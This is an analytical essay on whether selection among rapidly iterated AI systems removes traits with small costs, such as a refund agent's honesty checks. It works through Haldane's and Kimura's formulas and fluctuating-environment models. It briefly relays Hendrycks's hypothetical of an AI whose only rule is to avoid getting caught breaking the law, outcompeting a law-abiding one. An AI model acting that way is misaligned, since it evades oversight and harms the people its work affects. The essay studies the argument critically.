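# Whether Rapid Iteration of AI Systems Removes Small Costs Before Conditions Change

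## What does it mean for selection to remove a small cost?

Natural selection occurs when members of a population differ, pass on their differences, and multiply at different rates because of them. The kinds that multiply more slowly make up a shrinking share of the population. Biologists developed the theory for living things, but in principle it applies to anything that people or machines copy with variations. A number of researchers now use it to think about AI systems, which companies copy, modify and eventually replace. One open question in this work is whether competition removes a feature that makes an AI system only slightly less successful than its rivals before conditions change.

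Suppose two AI agents handle refund requests for online shops. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a database.) The two agents run on the same model, have the same tools and do equally good work. They differ only in their goals. One aims never to leave a customer with a false belief about the refund rules, so it checks each message before sending it. The checks take computing time, so this agent uses 1% more resources than the other for the same day's work. The shops did not ask for the checks and see no benefit from them.

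The 1% is an illustrative figure chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not a measurement of what having goals costs an AI system. The real cost would depend on the goal and the job, and could sometimes be zero or even negative, since an agent that checks its messages may also make fewer expensive mistakes.

A *trait* is any heritable feature of a system, such as a behaviour, a habit of style or a part of its goals. Here, the trait is the goal and the checks it requires. An agent with the trait is a *carrier*, and an otherwise equal agent without it is a *lean variant*. A *round* is one cycle in which variants compete and somebody copies the winners or builds on them, and it corresponds to a biological generation. The *cost* of a trait is the fraction by which carriers spread less than lean variants in one round. A *lineage* is a chain of systems in which each inherits weights (the numbers that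 training adjusts in a model), data, prompts or design from the one before.

The overhead and the cost are different quantities. The overhead is 1% on a computing bill, while the cost is how much more slowly the carrier spreads than the lean variant. The two match if, for example, a vendor has a fixed computing budget and expands each agent in proportion to the work it completes. The lean variant then completes 101 refunds for every 100 the carrier completes, so it grows about 1% faster. But with the same overhead, the cost is close to zero if shops ignore price differences as small as 1%, and close to 100% if every shop runs the same price comparison and takes the cheapest offer.

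Selection removes the cost of the checks by reducing the share of agents that carry it to nearly nothing. Each remaining carrier still bears the full 1% cost for as long as it runs. If half of all refund agents are carriers and the cost is 1%, carriers make up about 49.75% of the population after one round, and slightly less after the next. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Kenneth Harris, 2026) defines a trait as one that "dies out" if its share of the population tends to zero as time goes to infinity. That definition is right for proving theorems, but practical use also requires choosing a share that counts as gone and a number of rounds in which to reach it.

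### The conditions for selection

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection. Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems meet all three. Variation means individuals differ, as the two refund agents do. Heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention, means later versions resemble earlier ones. Differential success means some variants spread faster than others. None of this depends on genes, and Hendrycks finds the same pattern in web browsers, legal systems and car designs.

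In an appendix, Hendrycks gives a stricter definition, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Selection acts against a trait only if its carriers spread less partly because of that trait. If the agent with the checks loses customers because its vendor has a slow website, selection is acting against the website, and the checks become less common only because they happen to accompany it.

At present humans do most of the selecting. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that the choices of developers, consumers and regulators help decide which models people use, ban or copy. Harris defines an AI's fitness as the computing resources that humans give its descendants. Hendrycks thinks it matters little here whether selection is artificial or natural, because a developer who picks the more competitive agent to keep up with rivals has the same effect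 as natural selection. Artificial selection might still be gentler when the person selecting is free to keep a costly trait, as a breeder can with one she likes. So Hendrycks seems right about a vendor who cuts an unexplained 1% from the bill, but less so if the vendor knows what the checks behind that 1% are for.

Hammond and colleagues distinguish competition from selection because competitive pressure can exist where nothing is able to adapt. If two refund agents compete for the same customers for a year and nobody copies, drops or revises either of them, no round of selection has taken place.

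When the cost is small, heredity is the condition most open to doubt. Hendrycks requires only some similarity between one version and the next. Even a model trained from scratch meets this requirement, because developers reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. That much inheritance is enough for selection to occur, but not enough for it to finish removing a small cost. Harris uses a much stricter definition, under which a trait is heritable only if every descendant of a carrier also has it, and warns that advanced AIs may design descendants that share little with their parents after a single generation.

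The gap between those two standards matters a lot at 1%. Suppose that each redesign of the refund agent has a one in ten chance of flipping the trait, adding the checks where they were absent or dropping them where they were present, for reasons unrelated to their cost. Selection then never removes the trait, however many rounds pass and however steady the cost is. The share of carriers settles at about 49%, where the flips add as many carriers each round as the 1% cost removes. A cost of 50% would still lower the share noticeably, but selection can remove a 1% cost only if the trait is passed on quite faithfully from one version to the next.

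### The argument from speed

Hendrycks argues that evolution depends on the number of generations, not the number of years. A human generation takes decades, but Hendrycks writes that several AI generations could fit into a few minutes, and millions or billions into one human lifetime; AI systems that modify their own code might do so hundreds or thousands of times an hour. In the lecture slides *Introduction to ML Safety*, Hendrycks (2024) expects new versions "on a second-by-second basis". In TIME's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, Hendrycks notes that scientists have seen meaningful evolutionary change in fruit flies within ten generations, and suggests that AIs could evolve faster than that.

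On this view, the three conditions already guarantee that selection acts on AI systems, and only its strength is open to dispute. Hendrycks expects the pressure to be high if AIs adapt quickly, many different kinds of them exist, and companies and countries compete hard.

By this reasoning, the refund agents' checks seem bound to disappear. A 1% handicap hardly shows in any one round, but it compounds whether or not anyone notices it. If there are millions of rounds, even a 0.01% handicap has time to compound, so selection would remove any goal that handicaps its carrier at all.

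Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* is about selfish behaviour and does not extend its argument to very small overheads. Its closest example to the refund agent is an AI with a firm rule against breaking the law. Such an AI has fewer options than a rival whose rule is only to avoid getting caught, so it tends to lose. That handicap might be large. Applying the argument to overheads of a percent or less requires the further premise that their effects compound without interruption. Older arguments that competition gradually removes any value that hinders its holder more than it helps rely on the same premise.

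Two of the facts about speed also matter less when the cost is small. Ten rounds of selection at a cost of 1% would take the carriers from 50% of the population to about 47.5%. Where biologists see marked change in so few generations, as in fruit flies, the differences in success were presumably much bigger. A round of selection also requires somebody or something to compare versions and keep the better one, so an agent could modify its own code thousands of times an hour without completing a single round. Similarly, Hammond and colleagues liken gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights in many small steps during training, to the growth of a single organism, and the choices of developers and users to the forces that decide which organisms survive. Counting every small change inside one system as a generation would greatly overstate the number of rounds.

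In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks's paper had no explicit model, given that evolutionary biology and economics have so many. This was a fair request, because very many rounds of selection make the removal of a cost more likely, a very small cost makes it less likely, and a verbal argument cannot settle which effect is larger.

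### The reply that conditions change

As a rule of thumb, the number of rounds selection needs to make substantial progress against a cost is one divided by that cost, so a 1% cost takes on the order of a hundred rounds. The reply to the argument from speed is that the cost will change before then, because tasks, architectures and prices all change. A regulator might start fining shops for misleading messages, which would make the checks profitable. The next model might do the checking while writing the message, with no extra computation. Or the shops might switch to other software, and these two agents would stop competing.

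Hendrycks grants much of this. He says that variation is less useful in a static environment, but that most real conditions change constantly and a varied population copes better with change. He uses this point to argue that AIs will vary, but it also fits poorly with the idea that a cost stays constant until selection has removed every carrier.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives an example of a trait whose cost depends on its carriers' environment. In its model, copies of an agent choose between finishing a task and observing a rule of conduct, and only the copies that took the rewarded action reproduce. In a sandbox that rewards only finished tasks, a lineage that always chooses the task grows fastest, because any copy that observes the rule fails to reproduce. But if the environment rewards conduct in a random 20% of generations, the task-only lineage dies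 out the first time this happens.

In that setting, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run splits its copies, with 80% choosing the task and 20% following the rule. Yet a copy that follows this mixture is rewarded only 68% of the time, compared with 80% for one that always chooses the task. Someone who looked at a typical generation would conclude that rule-following is a pure cost, and would wrongly predict which lineage will survive.

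The model assumes that all copies face the same conditions in each generation and that those that choose wrongly leave no descendants. Brennan and colleagues note that the best split can change if either assumption fails. Few refund agents are kept or dropped because of a single day's results. Still, the model shows that "costly in most rounds" does not imply "costly on the whole", and the argument from speed depends on the second claim.

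### Three questions that need separate answers

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating three questions: how many rounds of selection it takes to remove a small cost, how many rounds occur, and whether the trait stays costly throughout.

The number of rounds needed depends on the size of the cost and on how common the lean variants are at the start. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population whose environment changes once, permanently, when only some members already have the behaviour that suits the new conditions. Under selection alone, the population takes longer to adapt the rarer those members are, and each tenfold drop in their starting share adds roughly the same delay. If there are none, the population never adapts, because the model has no mutation to supply them. Similarly, if every refund agent in a market runs the checks, selection can't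 remove the checks until somebody builds an agent without them.

Lo and Zhao also let the badly adapted members learn and pass on what they have learned. The wait for adaptation then has an upper limit, however rare the good behaviour was at the start. This weakens the arguments on both sides. A developer who spots the 1% and deliberately deletes the checks removes the trait from that agent without waiting for selection, so the argument about rounds does not apply. The reply from changing conditions needs the next change to arrive before adaptation is complete, which the model does not show because it only measures how long adaptation takes after one change.

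How many rounds of selection occur depends on the AI industry, and informed people disagree about the number. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defend their warning about AI systems that evolve. The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution of such systems would be a serious threat but thinks they overstate how close it is. The number also depends on which systems are considered. A vendor that reviews its refund agents twice a year would go through far fewer rounds than a swarm of agents that copy one another's prompts every hour, even if both ran on the same model. Müller and colleagues distinguish "breeder" settings, in which humans control the process, from open "ecosystem" settings, but Rana and Singh (2026) complain in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that nobody has made this distinction measurable.

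Whether the trait stays costly is also a separate question, since conditions can change without affecting it. If the price of computing falls, both refund agents become cheaper, but the carrier still costs 1% more than its twin. A change interrupts selection only if it alters the difference between carriers and lean variants, or reintroduces carriers after selection has reduced their share. Harris shows that in the second case a trait can keep regaining a substantial share of the population indefinitely without ever holding on to it. So a long list of upheavals in the AI market is weak evidence on its own, and so is a large number of generations. Each has to be compared with the number of rounds selection needs to remove a cost of a given size, which can be calculated.

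## How many rounds does it take to remove a trait of cost s?

Suppose for now that the cost stays at s in every round, that copies always resemble their originals, and that the population is large enough for luck to average out. Even then, the share of carriers falls by a different amount each round. A 1% cost lowers the share by a quarter of a percentage point when half the refund agents are carriers, but by only a hundredth of a point when 99% of them are. The *odds* of carriers, meaning the number of carriers divided by the number of lean variants, are easier to work with because they shrink by the same proportion every round.

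To see why, let each lean variant leave W copies in a round, on average. Each carrier then leaves W(1 − s). Dividing carriers by lean variants cancels the W, so each round multiplies the odds by 1 − s. After T rounds:

final odds = starting odds × (1 − s)ᵀ

Because W drops out, market growth does not affect the odds. A round in which the number of refund agents grows a thousandfold changes the odds exactly as much as a round in which the number stays the same, so making many copies is not equivalent to going through many rounds.

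The biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out this rule in the 1920s, in a series of papers that put natural selection into numbers. Haldane (1924), in *A Mathematical Theory of Natural and Artificial Selection*, derived it for organisms that reproduce without mating, which is the closest biological match to copying software, and remarked that it needs no assumption about the total size of the population. Solving for T with natural logarithms gives the number of rounds:

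T = ln(starting odds / final odds) / −ln(1 − s)

When s is small, −ln(1 − s) is almost exactly s, and the formula simplifies to T ≈ ln(starting odds / final odds) / s. Both versions appear in LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection*, a chapter of the geneticist Graham Coop's textbook. The simpler one is the source of the rule of thumb that selection takes about 1/s rounds. That rule leaves out the logarithm, which depends on how far the odds have to fall and makes the number of rounds much larger than 1/s for a common trait.

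### From nearly everyone to nearly no one

After 1/s rounds, the odds have fallen by a factor of e, or about 2.7. For the refund agents, that takes 100 rounds. If half of them ran the checks at the start, about 27% still do. If 99% did, 97.3% still do, and an observer of the market could easily conclude that there was no selection against the checks.

A reasonable standard for removal is a fall in carriers from 99% to 1%. The odds then go from 99 to 1/99, a factor of 9,801, whose natural logarithm is about 9.19. Removal therefore takes about 9.19/s rounds, about nine times the rule of thumb. The table gives the exact figures for this fall and two others.

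| Cost per round | 50% carriers to 1% | 99% carriers to 1% | One lean variant in a million to one carrier in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 rounds | 87 rounds | 262 rounds |
| 1% | 457 | 914 | 2,749 |
| 0.1% | 4,593 | 9,186 | 27,617 |
| 0.01% | 45,949 | 91,898 | 276,296 |

Haldane calculated that for a trait with a disadvantage of one in a thousand, the fall in frequency from 99% to 1% takes 9,184 generations, two fewer than the exact figure.

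The decline is uneven. At a cost of 1%, the carriers' share takes 239 rounds to fall from 99% to 90%, another 437 to fall to 10%, and a last 239 to reach 1%. Plotted over time, the share forms a stretched S, although the logarithm of the odds falls in a straight line with slope s. Barton (2016), in lecture notes on population genetics, uses this straight line to show that a type with a 1% advantage that starts at one in 100,000 needs over a thousand generations to become common, with little visible change for most of that time, and then passes through the middle range much faster.

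One per cent of a million refund agents is ten thousand, and a person worried about what those agents do might want a stricter standard. The last column of the table gives the number of rounds needed to go from a single lean variant to a single remaining carrier of the checks, which LibreTexts approximates as (2/s) ln N in a population of N. This standard triples the number of rounds. Population size enters only through its logarithm, so a population of a million takes just twice as long as a population of a thousand. But a tenfold error in estimating s produces a tenfold error in the answer, so predicting what happens to the checks depends mainly on measuring s well.

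These figures also describe the fastest kind of inheritance. When Haldane repeated the calculation for a sexual species in which one copy of a gene is enough to show its full effect, the same change took 16,582 generations instead of 9,184, because many copies of the gene being replaced are in individuals that do not show its effect. An agent that somebody copies whole has no hidden copies of this kind.

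Competition confined to separate groups slows the removal of a costly trait under any kind of inheritance. Haldane's example is three litters of 20 embryos, each with room for only ten. One litter is all strong, one is all weak, and one is half and half. Where the two kinds compete, the strong survive at one and a half times the rate of the weak. Free competition among all 60 embryos would leave 18 strong and 12 weak. Competition within litters leaves 16 strong and 14 weak, because a strong embryo gains nothing from competing with equally strong siblings. The logarithm of the odds therefore changes by about a third as much as it would under free competition. The same would happen with refund agents if each vendor compared only its own agents and kept a fixed share of the market. A vendor whose agents all ran the checks would keep paying the extra 1% and would contribute nothing to the change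 in the overall odds.

### The smallest cost that a given number of rounds can remove

The formula can also be used to estimate the cost from the number of rounds, which is often easier to find out. Haldane used his version this way for the peppered moth. A dark form of the moth appeared in Manchester in 1848, and by about 1900 it had completely replaced the pale form. Haldane assumed that the dark form made up at most 1% of the moths in 1848 and at least 99% fifty years later. The moth usually has one brood a year, so the change took about 50 generations. Allowing for sexual inheritance, he concluded that the pale form must have been at a disadvantage of at least 33%, with three dark moths surviving for every two pale ones.

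For systems that people copy whole, the smallest cost that R rounds can take from 99% to 1% is:

smallest removable cost = 1 − exp(−9.19 / R)

| Rounds available (R) | Smallest removable cost |
|---|---|
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 37% |
| 50 | 17% |
| 100 | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.91% |
| 10,000 | 0.092% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00092% |

Above about a hundred rounds, the threshold is close to 9.19/R. If carriers start at 50% instead of 99%, it is about half that, or 4.6/R.

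The millions of generations that Hendrycks expects would be enough to remove an overhead of a thousandth of a per cent, if that cost stayed constant. Twenty rounds would not remove even a trait that reduced its carriers' growth by a third in every round. The arithmetic behind the argument from speed is therefore sound if there are millions of rounds, and badly wrong if there are only dozens. In either case, it doesn't follow that competition removes every overhead, however small, because the threshold falls as R grows but never reaches zero. A claim that a trait's cost is too high for it to last must specify both the cost and the number of rounds.

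A cost below the threshold still has some effect. Over 100 rounds, a cost of 5% reduces carriers from 99% to about 37%. For some purposes, this large drop may be all that matters. But the trait is still far from removed, and the many remaining carriers could multiply if the cost later reversed.

### Waiting for a lean variant

All of this assumes that some lean variants exist. If none do, the starting odds are infinite and the formula gives no answer until somebody produces a lean variant. Its line must then survive the first few rounds, when it is rare enough to die out by chance.

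The statistician R. A. Fisher first analysed this early danger in 1922, according to *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, and Haldane took it up in 1927. The reasoning is short. In a market of steady size, a lean variant leaves about 1 + s copies per round on average, but the actual number varies: often none, sometimes one, sometimes two or three. Its line dies out if the lines of all its copies die out. In the standard model the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of independent chance events, and the survival chance π then satisfies

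1 − π = exp(−(1 + s)π)

For small s the solution is close to 2s, so at a cost of 1% a new lean variant has about a 2% chance of founding a lasting line. It has a 36% chance of leaving no copies in its first round. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* simulated a single favoured variant in a population of 250,000, with 200,000 runs for each value of s. The simulated probabilities were close to 2s when s was small and fell below it as s grew, as they must, because no probability can exceed 1.

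The smaller the cost, the lower the lean line's chance of survival, because it must reach more copies by luck before its advantage protects it. In *Noise-induced stabilization and fixation in fluctuating environment*, Meyer and Shnerb (2018) explain that a favoured variant's fate depends mostly on chance until it has about 1/s copies, after which it is almost safe. At a cost of 1%, the lean line has to reach about 100 copies mostly by luck, and a line with no advantage has a one in a hundred chance of doing so. This gives a survival chance of s rather than 2s. The difference comes from the details of who replaces whom in their model, so the factor of 2 does not apply to every model.

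A lean variant's chance of founding a lasting line depends on how unevenly success is spread. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives this chance as 2s divided by the variance in the number of offspring, which is close to 1 in the standard model. Success in software can be far more uneven. If one agent in a hundred gets a hundred copies each round and the rest get none, the variance is 99. A variant with a 1% advantage then has about a 0.02% chance of founding a lasting line, roughly a hundredth of its chance in the standard model. A small saving is therefore unlikely to make a difference in a market where a few hits supply nearly all the descendants, even though such a market looks fiercely competitive.

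The wait for a successful lean variant follows from the survival chance. If there are N agents, and each has a probability μ per round of turning into a lean variant, then Nμ lean variants arise per round and about 2s of them succeed. The average wait is the reciprocal:

waiting time ≈ 1 / (N × μ × 2s)

If 10,000 refund agents all run the checks and one redesign in a million drops them, a variant without them appears once every 100 rounds on average. One in fifty of these variants survives, so the average wait for a surviving one is 5,000 rounds. It then needs about 1,800 rounds to take over. If one redesign in ten thousand drops the checks, the wait is only 50 rounds, which is short compared with the takeover. The rate of such redesigns, μ, can therefore determine whether a trait is removed before conditions change, and for most traits of AI systems nobody has measured it. Both the wait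 and the takeover are also proportional to 1/s, so they take longer when the cost is smaller.

The wait is much shorter if lean variants already exist when a cost first appears. LibreTexts illustrates this with human variants of the gene G6PD that protect against malaria. A single copy with a 5% advantage has only about a 10% chance of lasting. But the textbook estimates that between 40 and 400 copies already existed when malaria arrived, and the chance that 40 copies would all fail is about 1.5%. For the refund agents, where each lean variant has a 2% chance, about 35 of them give even odds that at least one survives. A new cost would therefore begin to disappear almost at once in a market with varied agents, but might persist for a very long time if the agents were identical.

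### When chance outweighs the cost

Luck can eliminate new variants, and in a small population it can also determine which variant takes over. Which refund agents get copied depends partly on events unrelated to the checks, such as a vendor running out of funding or a demonstration going badly in front of an important customer. If N agents compete, luck alone will leave the whole population descended from one of them after on the order of N rounds. Selection needs on the order of 1/s rounds to have a noticeable effect. When N is much smaller than 1/s, luck determines the outcome before selection can, which is why selection has little effect on costs below about 1/N.

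The Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura gave the general formula for the outcome. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, treated random changes in a variant's share as a process like diffusion and derived the chance that the variant ends up with the whole population. He credited Fisher, Haldane and Sewall Wright with the earlier special cases, and noted that the method also holds for organisms that reproduce asexually. For organisms with one copy of each gene, Barton writes the result as follows, where p is the starting share of lean variants and s their advantage (practically the same number as the carriers' cost when both are small):

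chance that lean variants take over = (1 − exp(−2Nsp)) / (1 − exp(−2Ns))

If half the refund agents are lean and the other half carry a cost of 1%, the lean variants take over 99.995% of the time in a population of 1,000, and 73% of the time in a population of 100. In a population of ten, they take over 52.5% of the time, only slightly above the 50% expected if the trait had no cost. In the remaining cases, the costlier agents take over.

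Large populations are very good at keeping out small costs that are not already present. *Genotype by random environmental interactions gives an advantage to non-favored minor alleles* (Mahdipour-Shirayeh, Darooneh and colleagues, 2017) starts from a model in which a single carrier's chance of invading a lean population shrinks exponentially with the population size, N. Among 1,000 agents, a carrier with a 1% cost has a chance of about one in 2.3 million, compared with one in a thousand for an agent with no cost.

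In a small population, selection cannot reliably remove a small cost, even with unlimited rounds and constant conditions. Suppose that redesigns are rare and equally likely to add the checks or to drop them. The population will occasionally switch between all carriers and all lean variants. Barton shows that switches towards the lean type succeed exp(2Ns) times as often as switches away from it. For 100 agents and a 1% cost, this factor is about 7.4, so in the long run the population consists of carriers about 12% of the time. For ten agents, the factor is 1.2 and the population consists of carriers 45% of the time.

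Kimura (1995), in *Limitations of Darwinian selection in a finite population*, gives rough limits for when luck dominates and when selection does. A variant behaves as if it had no advantage when 4Ns is far below 1, and selection dominates when Ns is 2 or more. Kimura was writing about sexual species, but the limits also apply to agents as order-of-magnitude estimates. For a 1% cost, selection dominates with 200 agents or more, and luck dominates with far fewer than 25.

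The N in these formulas is roughly the number of breeding adults, or for AI systems, the number of separate candidates for copying. A million instances of one model that a vendor always replaces together count as one candidate. If ten models compete and each is kept or replaced as a whole, N is about ten, and chance largely determines what happens to any trait with s below about 10%. The formulas also assume that copying is noisy. If every buyer always takes the cheapest offer, chance has little effect, and selection can still remove a small cost. Whether a small overhead survives in a small market therefore depends heavily on how carefully buyers compare offers.

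Biologists have reason to take this limit seriously in nature. In *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level* (1968), Kimura used differences between mammalian proteins to estimate that one unit of DNA had been replaced throughout the population every two years or so. Haldane had estimated that selection could sustain only about one replacement every 300 generations. Kimura concluded that selection could not have driven most of the changes and that most of the variants involved must have been neutral or nearly so, each with a chance of taking over roughly equal to its starting share of the population.

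A population also has a limited capacity to select against many small costs at once. Selection works by letting some members leave fewer descendants, and there are only so many descendants to go round. If n traits each cost s, and L is the fraction of the population that selection can eliminate in a round, then Kimura finds that ns can be no larger than about −ln(1 − L). Each trait also needs s above 2/N to stand out from luck. Together these give a ceiling:

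n < −(N/2) × ln(1 − L)

Large mammals can spare perhaps 10% of each generation, which limits them to about 50 traits at a time in a population of 1,000. AI developers can discard far more. If they discard 99% of candidates in every round, the same formula allows about 2,300 traits. But Kimura's calculation relies on sexual reproduction, which shuffles genes so that selection can act on each one more or less separately. Developers who copy an agent whole keep or reject all of its traits together, so the saving from dropping the checks may be lost if the agent is worse at something else. Haldane saw the same drawback in organisms that reproduce without mating. Selection acts on them faster, but this only partly makes up for their inability to combine good variations from different lines.

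## What happens when the cost changes before the trait is gone?

All the figures so far are for checks that cost the same in every round. Suppose a regulator fines shops for misleading messages in some periods but not in others. While the fines are in force, the checks save shops money, so carriers spread faster than lean variants. When enforcement stops, the checks only add costs again.

An *epoch* is a stretch of rounds during which a trait's cost stays the same. The *average cost*, s, is the mean cost over all the epochs the trait passes through, with benefits counted as negative costs. If each epoch lasts τ rounds and the cost swings by Δ around the average, the trait costs s + Δ per round in a bad epoch and s − Δ in a good one, which is a benefit if Δ is larger than s. The example below uses an average cost of 1%, a swing of 10% and epochs of 10 rounds, so the checks cost 11% in bad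 epochs and bring a 9% benefit in good ones. These numbers, like the original 1%, are illustrative.

### Which average counts

Each round multiplies the odds by the carriers' relative fitness f, the number of copies a carrier leaves for each copy a lean variant leaves. Song and Zhang (2023), in *Effective fitness under fluctuating selection with genetic drift*, write out what follows if luck plays no part:

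final odds = starting odds × f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ = starting odds × (f_G)ⁿ

Here f_G is the *geometric mean fitness*, the nth root of the product of the n values. The order of the rounds makes no difference, so ten bad rounds followed by ten good ones give the same odds as alternating bad and good rounds.

The geometric mean gives a slightly higher cost than the ordinary average. A 10% loss followed by a 10% gain multiplies the odds by 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, so carriers lose about 0.5% per round even though the ordinary average of their costs is zero. A swing of Δ adds roughly Δ²/2 to the cost, which is negligible for small swings but here would raise an average cost of 1% to 1.5%. To keep the sums simple, s and Δ from here on measure changes in the natural logarithm of the odds (the log-odds). The log-odds fall by 0.11 in each bad round and rise by 0.09 in each good one.

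### Fast change, slow change and the range between

How much the average cost matters depends on how far the log-odds move within a single epoch, which is roughly Δτ.

If Δτ is far below 1, the odds hardly change before conditions reverse, so the outcome depends on the average cost. Suppose the fines switch on or off each round and half the refund agents start as carriers. The carriers' share drops to 47.3% in a bad round and recovers to 49.5% in the next. A constant cost of 1% would also leave it at 49.5% after two rounds.

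If epochs are very long, one type takes over before conditions change. Danino and Shnerb (2017), in *Fixation and absorption in a fluctuating environment*, put the threshold at about ln(N)/(s + Δ) rounds for a population of N. For a million refund agents, that is about 126 rounds. Starting from an even split, the checks disappear if the first epoch is bad, and the lean variants disappear if it is good. The 1% average has almost no effect on which type disappears.

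Murray and Young (2019), in *Neutral competition in a deterministically changing environment*, calculated how slow and fast cycles affect competition between two types in a population of 100. One type's advantage cycled regularly between 5% and −5%, averaging zero, and competition began at the peak. When a cycle lasted 1,000 generations, this type's chance of taking over was close to that under a permanent 5% advantage, which is about 92% if the two types start in equal numbers. When a cycle lasted 10 generations, the chance was close to 50%, as if the types were identical. A cycle of 100 generations gave a chance in between, which depended on where in the cycle competition began.

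In the intermediate range, an epoch is long enough to change the shares a lot but too short to remove the trait. McEnany and Good (2026), in *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments*, expect this range to be especially relevant to microbes, which have short generations and very large populations. With a 10% swing and a million agents, this range covers epochs of about 10 to 126 rounds, so the example's ten-round epochs are at its lower edge. If carriers start at 50%, one bad epoch lowers their share to 25%, whereas one good epoch raises it from 50% to 71%.

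These boundaries are measured in rounds, but many changes follow the calendar. If a regulator changes policy once a year, a market with two rounds a year is in the fast range, and the average cost determines the winner. A market with 500 rounds a year is in the slow range, and each year's conditions determine the winner. Faster iteration therefore makes a population fit its current conditions better, but it can make the long-run average matter less.

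### How long it takes for the average to show

Suppose that each epoch is good or bad at random, like the toss of a coin. Over T rounds, the average cost lowers the log-odds by sT. The swings add a random amount on top. There are T/τ epochs, and each moves the log-odds up or down by Δτ. Independent steps partly cancel, so the typical size of their sum grows only with the square root of their number:

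spread = Δτ × √(T/τ) = Δ√(Tτ)

The shift grows in proportion to T and the spread in proportion to √T, so the shift always wins eventually. The two are equal when

T = Δ²τ / s²

With an average cost of 1%, a swing of 10% and ten-round epochs, the expected decline in carriers takes 0.01 × 10 / 0.0001 = 1,000 rounds to reach one standard deviation of the random variation. Even then, in about one case in six, carriers are more common than at the start.

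| Rounds | Fall in log-odds due to the average cost | Spread due to the swings | Approximate chance that carriers have gained overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.2 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 16% |
| 4,000 | 40 | 20 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 32 | 0.1% |

A constant cost of 1% reduces the share of carriers from 99% to 1% in 914 rounds. With these swings, their share by then is close to unpredictable. It would be 99.3% if luck favored them by one standard deviation, but less than one in a million if luck went against them by the same amount. It takes about 5,700 rounds to be 98% sure that their share is 1% or less.

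Danino and Shnerb derive the same formula in a different way. In their model, the environment flips at random moments, so epochs vary in length. The log-odds follow a random walk whose variance grows by Δ²τ per round, where τ is now the average length of an epoch.

Random swings weaken the claim that selection removes even tiny overheads, because the number of rounds needed for the average cost to show is inversely proportional to the square of s. Making the cost ten times smaller multiplies that number by a hundred, whereas under a constant cost it multiplies the rounds needed to remove the trait by only ten. With the same swings and epochs, the effect of an average cost of 0.1% takes 100,000 rounds to match the spread, and that of 0.01% takes ten million. At a constant cost, those traits would fall from 99% to 1% in about 9,200 and 92,000 rounds. In this example, the swings begin to dominate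 when the average cost is below about 1.1%.

Dividing both sides of the formula by τ shows that the number of epochs needed is (Δ/s)², which is 100 in the example and does not depend on the number of rounds per epoch. If conditions change once a year, the average takes about a century to outweigh the swings, whether there are two rounds a year or ten, because extra rounds multiply the effects of the average and of each year's conditions by the same factor. This limits the argument from speed, but only if conditions change at a rate that doesn't depend on the pace of AI development. If faster development also makes conditions change faster, more epochs fit into a year and the average outweighs the swings sooner.

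All of this depends on the swings being irregular. If good and bad epochs strictly alternate, each good epoch cancels the swing of the bad one before it, and the log-odds always stay within Δτ of their trend. In the example, Δτ is 1, so the swings change when carriers reach 1% by at most about 100 rounds out of roughly 900.

Real conditions may alternate more regularly than coin tosses but less regularly than a clock. If good and bad epochs take turns but their lengths vary with a standard deviation of σ rounds, the spread is Δσ√(T/τ). For ten-round epochs with a standard deviation of 3.5 rounds, the shift equals the spread after about 120 rounds instead of 1,000. How much reversals delay a cost's removal therefore depends on whether the good and bad epochs balance, as well as on how often the cost reverses.

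### When a bad trait does as well as a good one

A new variant starts as a single copy and can take over or die out long before its average effect becomes apparent. In *Fate of a mutation in a fluctuating environment*, Cvijovic, Good and colleagues (2015) found that a mutation's average effect need not determine its fate, even when the mutation persists through many changes of environment. Over a broad range of conditions, selection failed to separate mutations that were substantially beneficial on average from those that were substantially harmful on average. Some mutations that helped in one environment but did more harm in another were more likely to take over than mutations that were always neutral or always beneficial.

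Danino and Shnerb give formulas for how large this effect can be. The table applies them to a single new copy in a population of 100,000, with a swing of 10% and epochs that last 10 rounds on average.

| Average effect of the new trait | Chance of taking over if the effect is constant | Chance of taking over with the swings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% benefit | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% benefit | 0.1% | 0.34% |
| none | 0.001% | 0.29% |
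| 0.1% cost | practically zero | 0.24% |
| 1% cost | practically zero | 0.03% |

With the swings, a trait with an average cost of 0.1% does nearly as well as one with an average benefit of 0.1%. It is more than twice as likely to take over as a trait that brings a steady 0.1% benefit every round. Large swings let a rare variant multiply quickly during a run of good epochs, and in a finite population a long enough run lets it take over the whole population.

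The swings also make a large population less effective at keeping out traits with small costs. As the population grows, a carrier's chance of invading a lean population shrinks as a power of the population's size rather than exponentially. In this example, with an average cost of 1%, doubling the population lowers the chance by about a quarter.

This changes the long-run outcome. Suppose, as before, that rare redesigns are equally likely to add the checks or drop them. With 100,000 agents and a constant cost of 0.1%, the market would almost never consist of carriers, but with the swings it does about 42% of the time. At an average cost of 1%, the figure is about 3%, so selection still strongly favours the lean variants in that case.

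Lean variants also have a harder start. At an average cost of 1%, a lean line now needs about 2,900 copies to be almost safe, instead of about 100, because a smaller line can still die out in a few epochs that favour the checks. At an average cost of 0.1%, the same formula gives a 24-digit number of copies. No market will ever hold that many agents, so the lean line's average advantage would never protect it.

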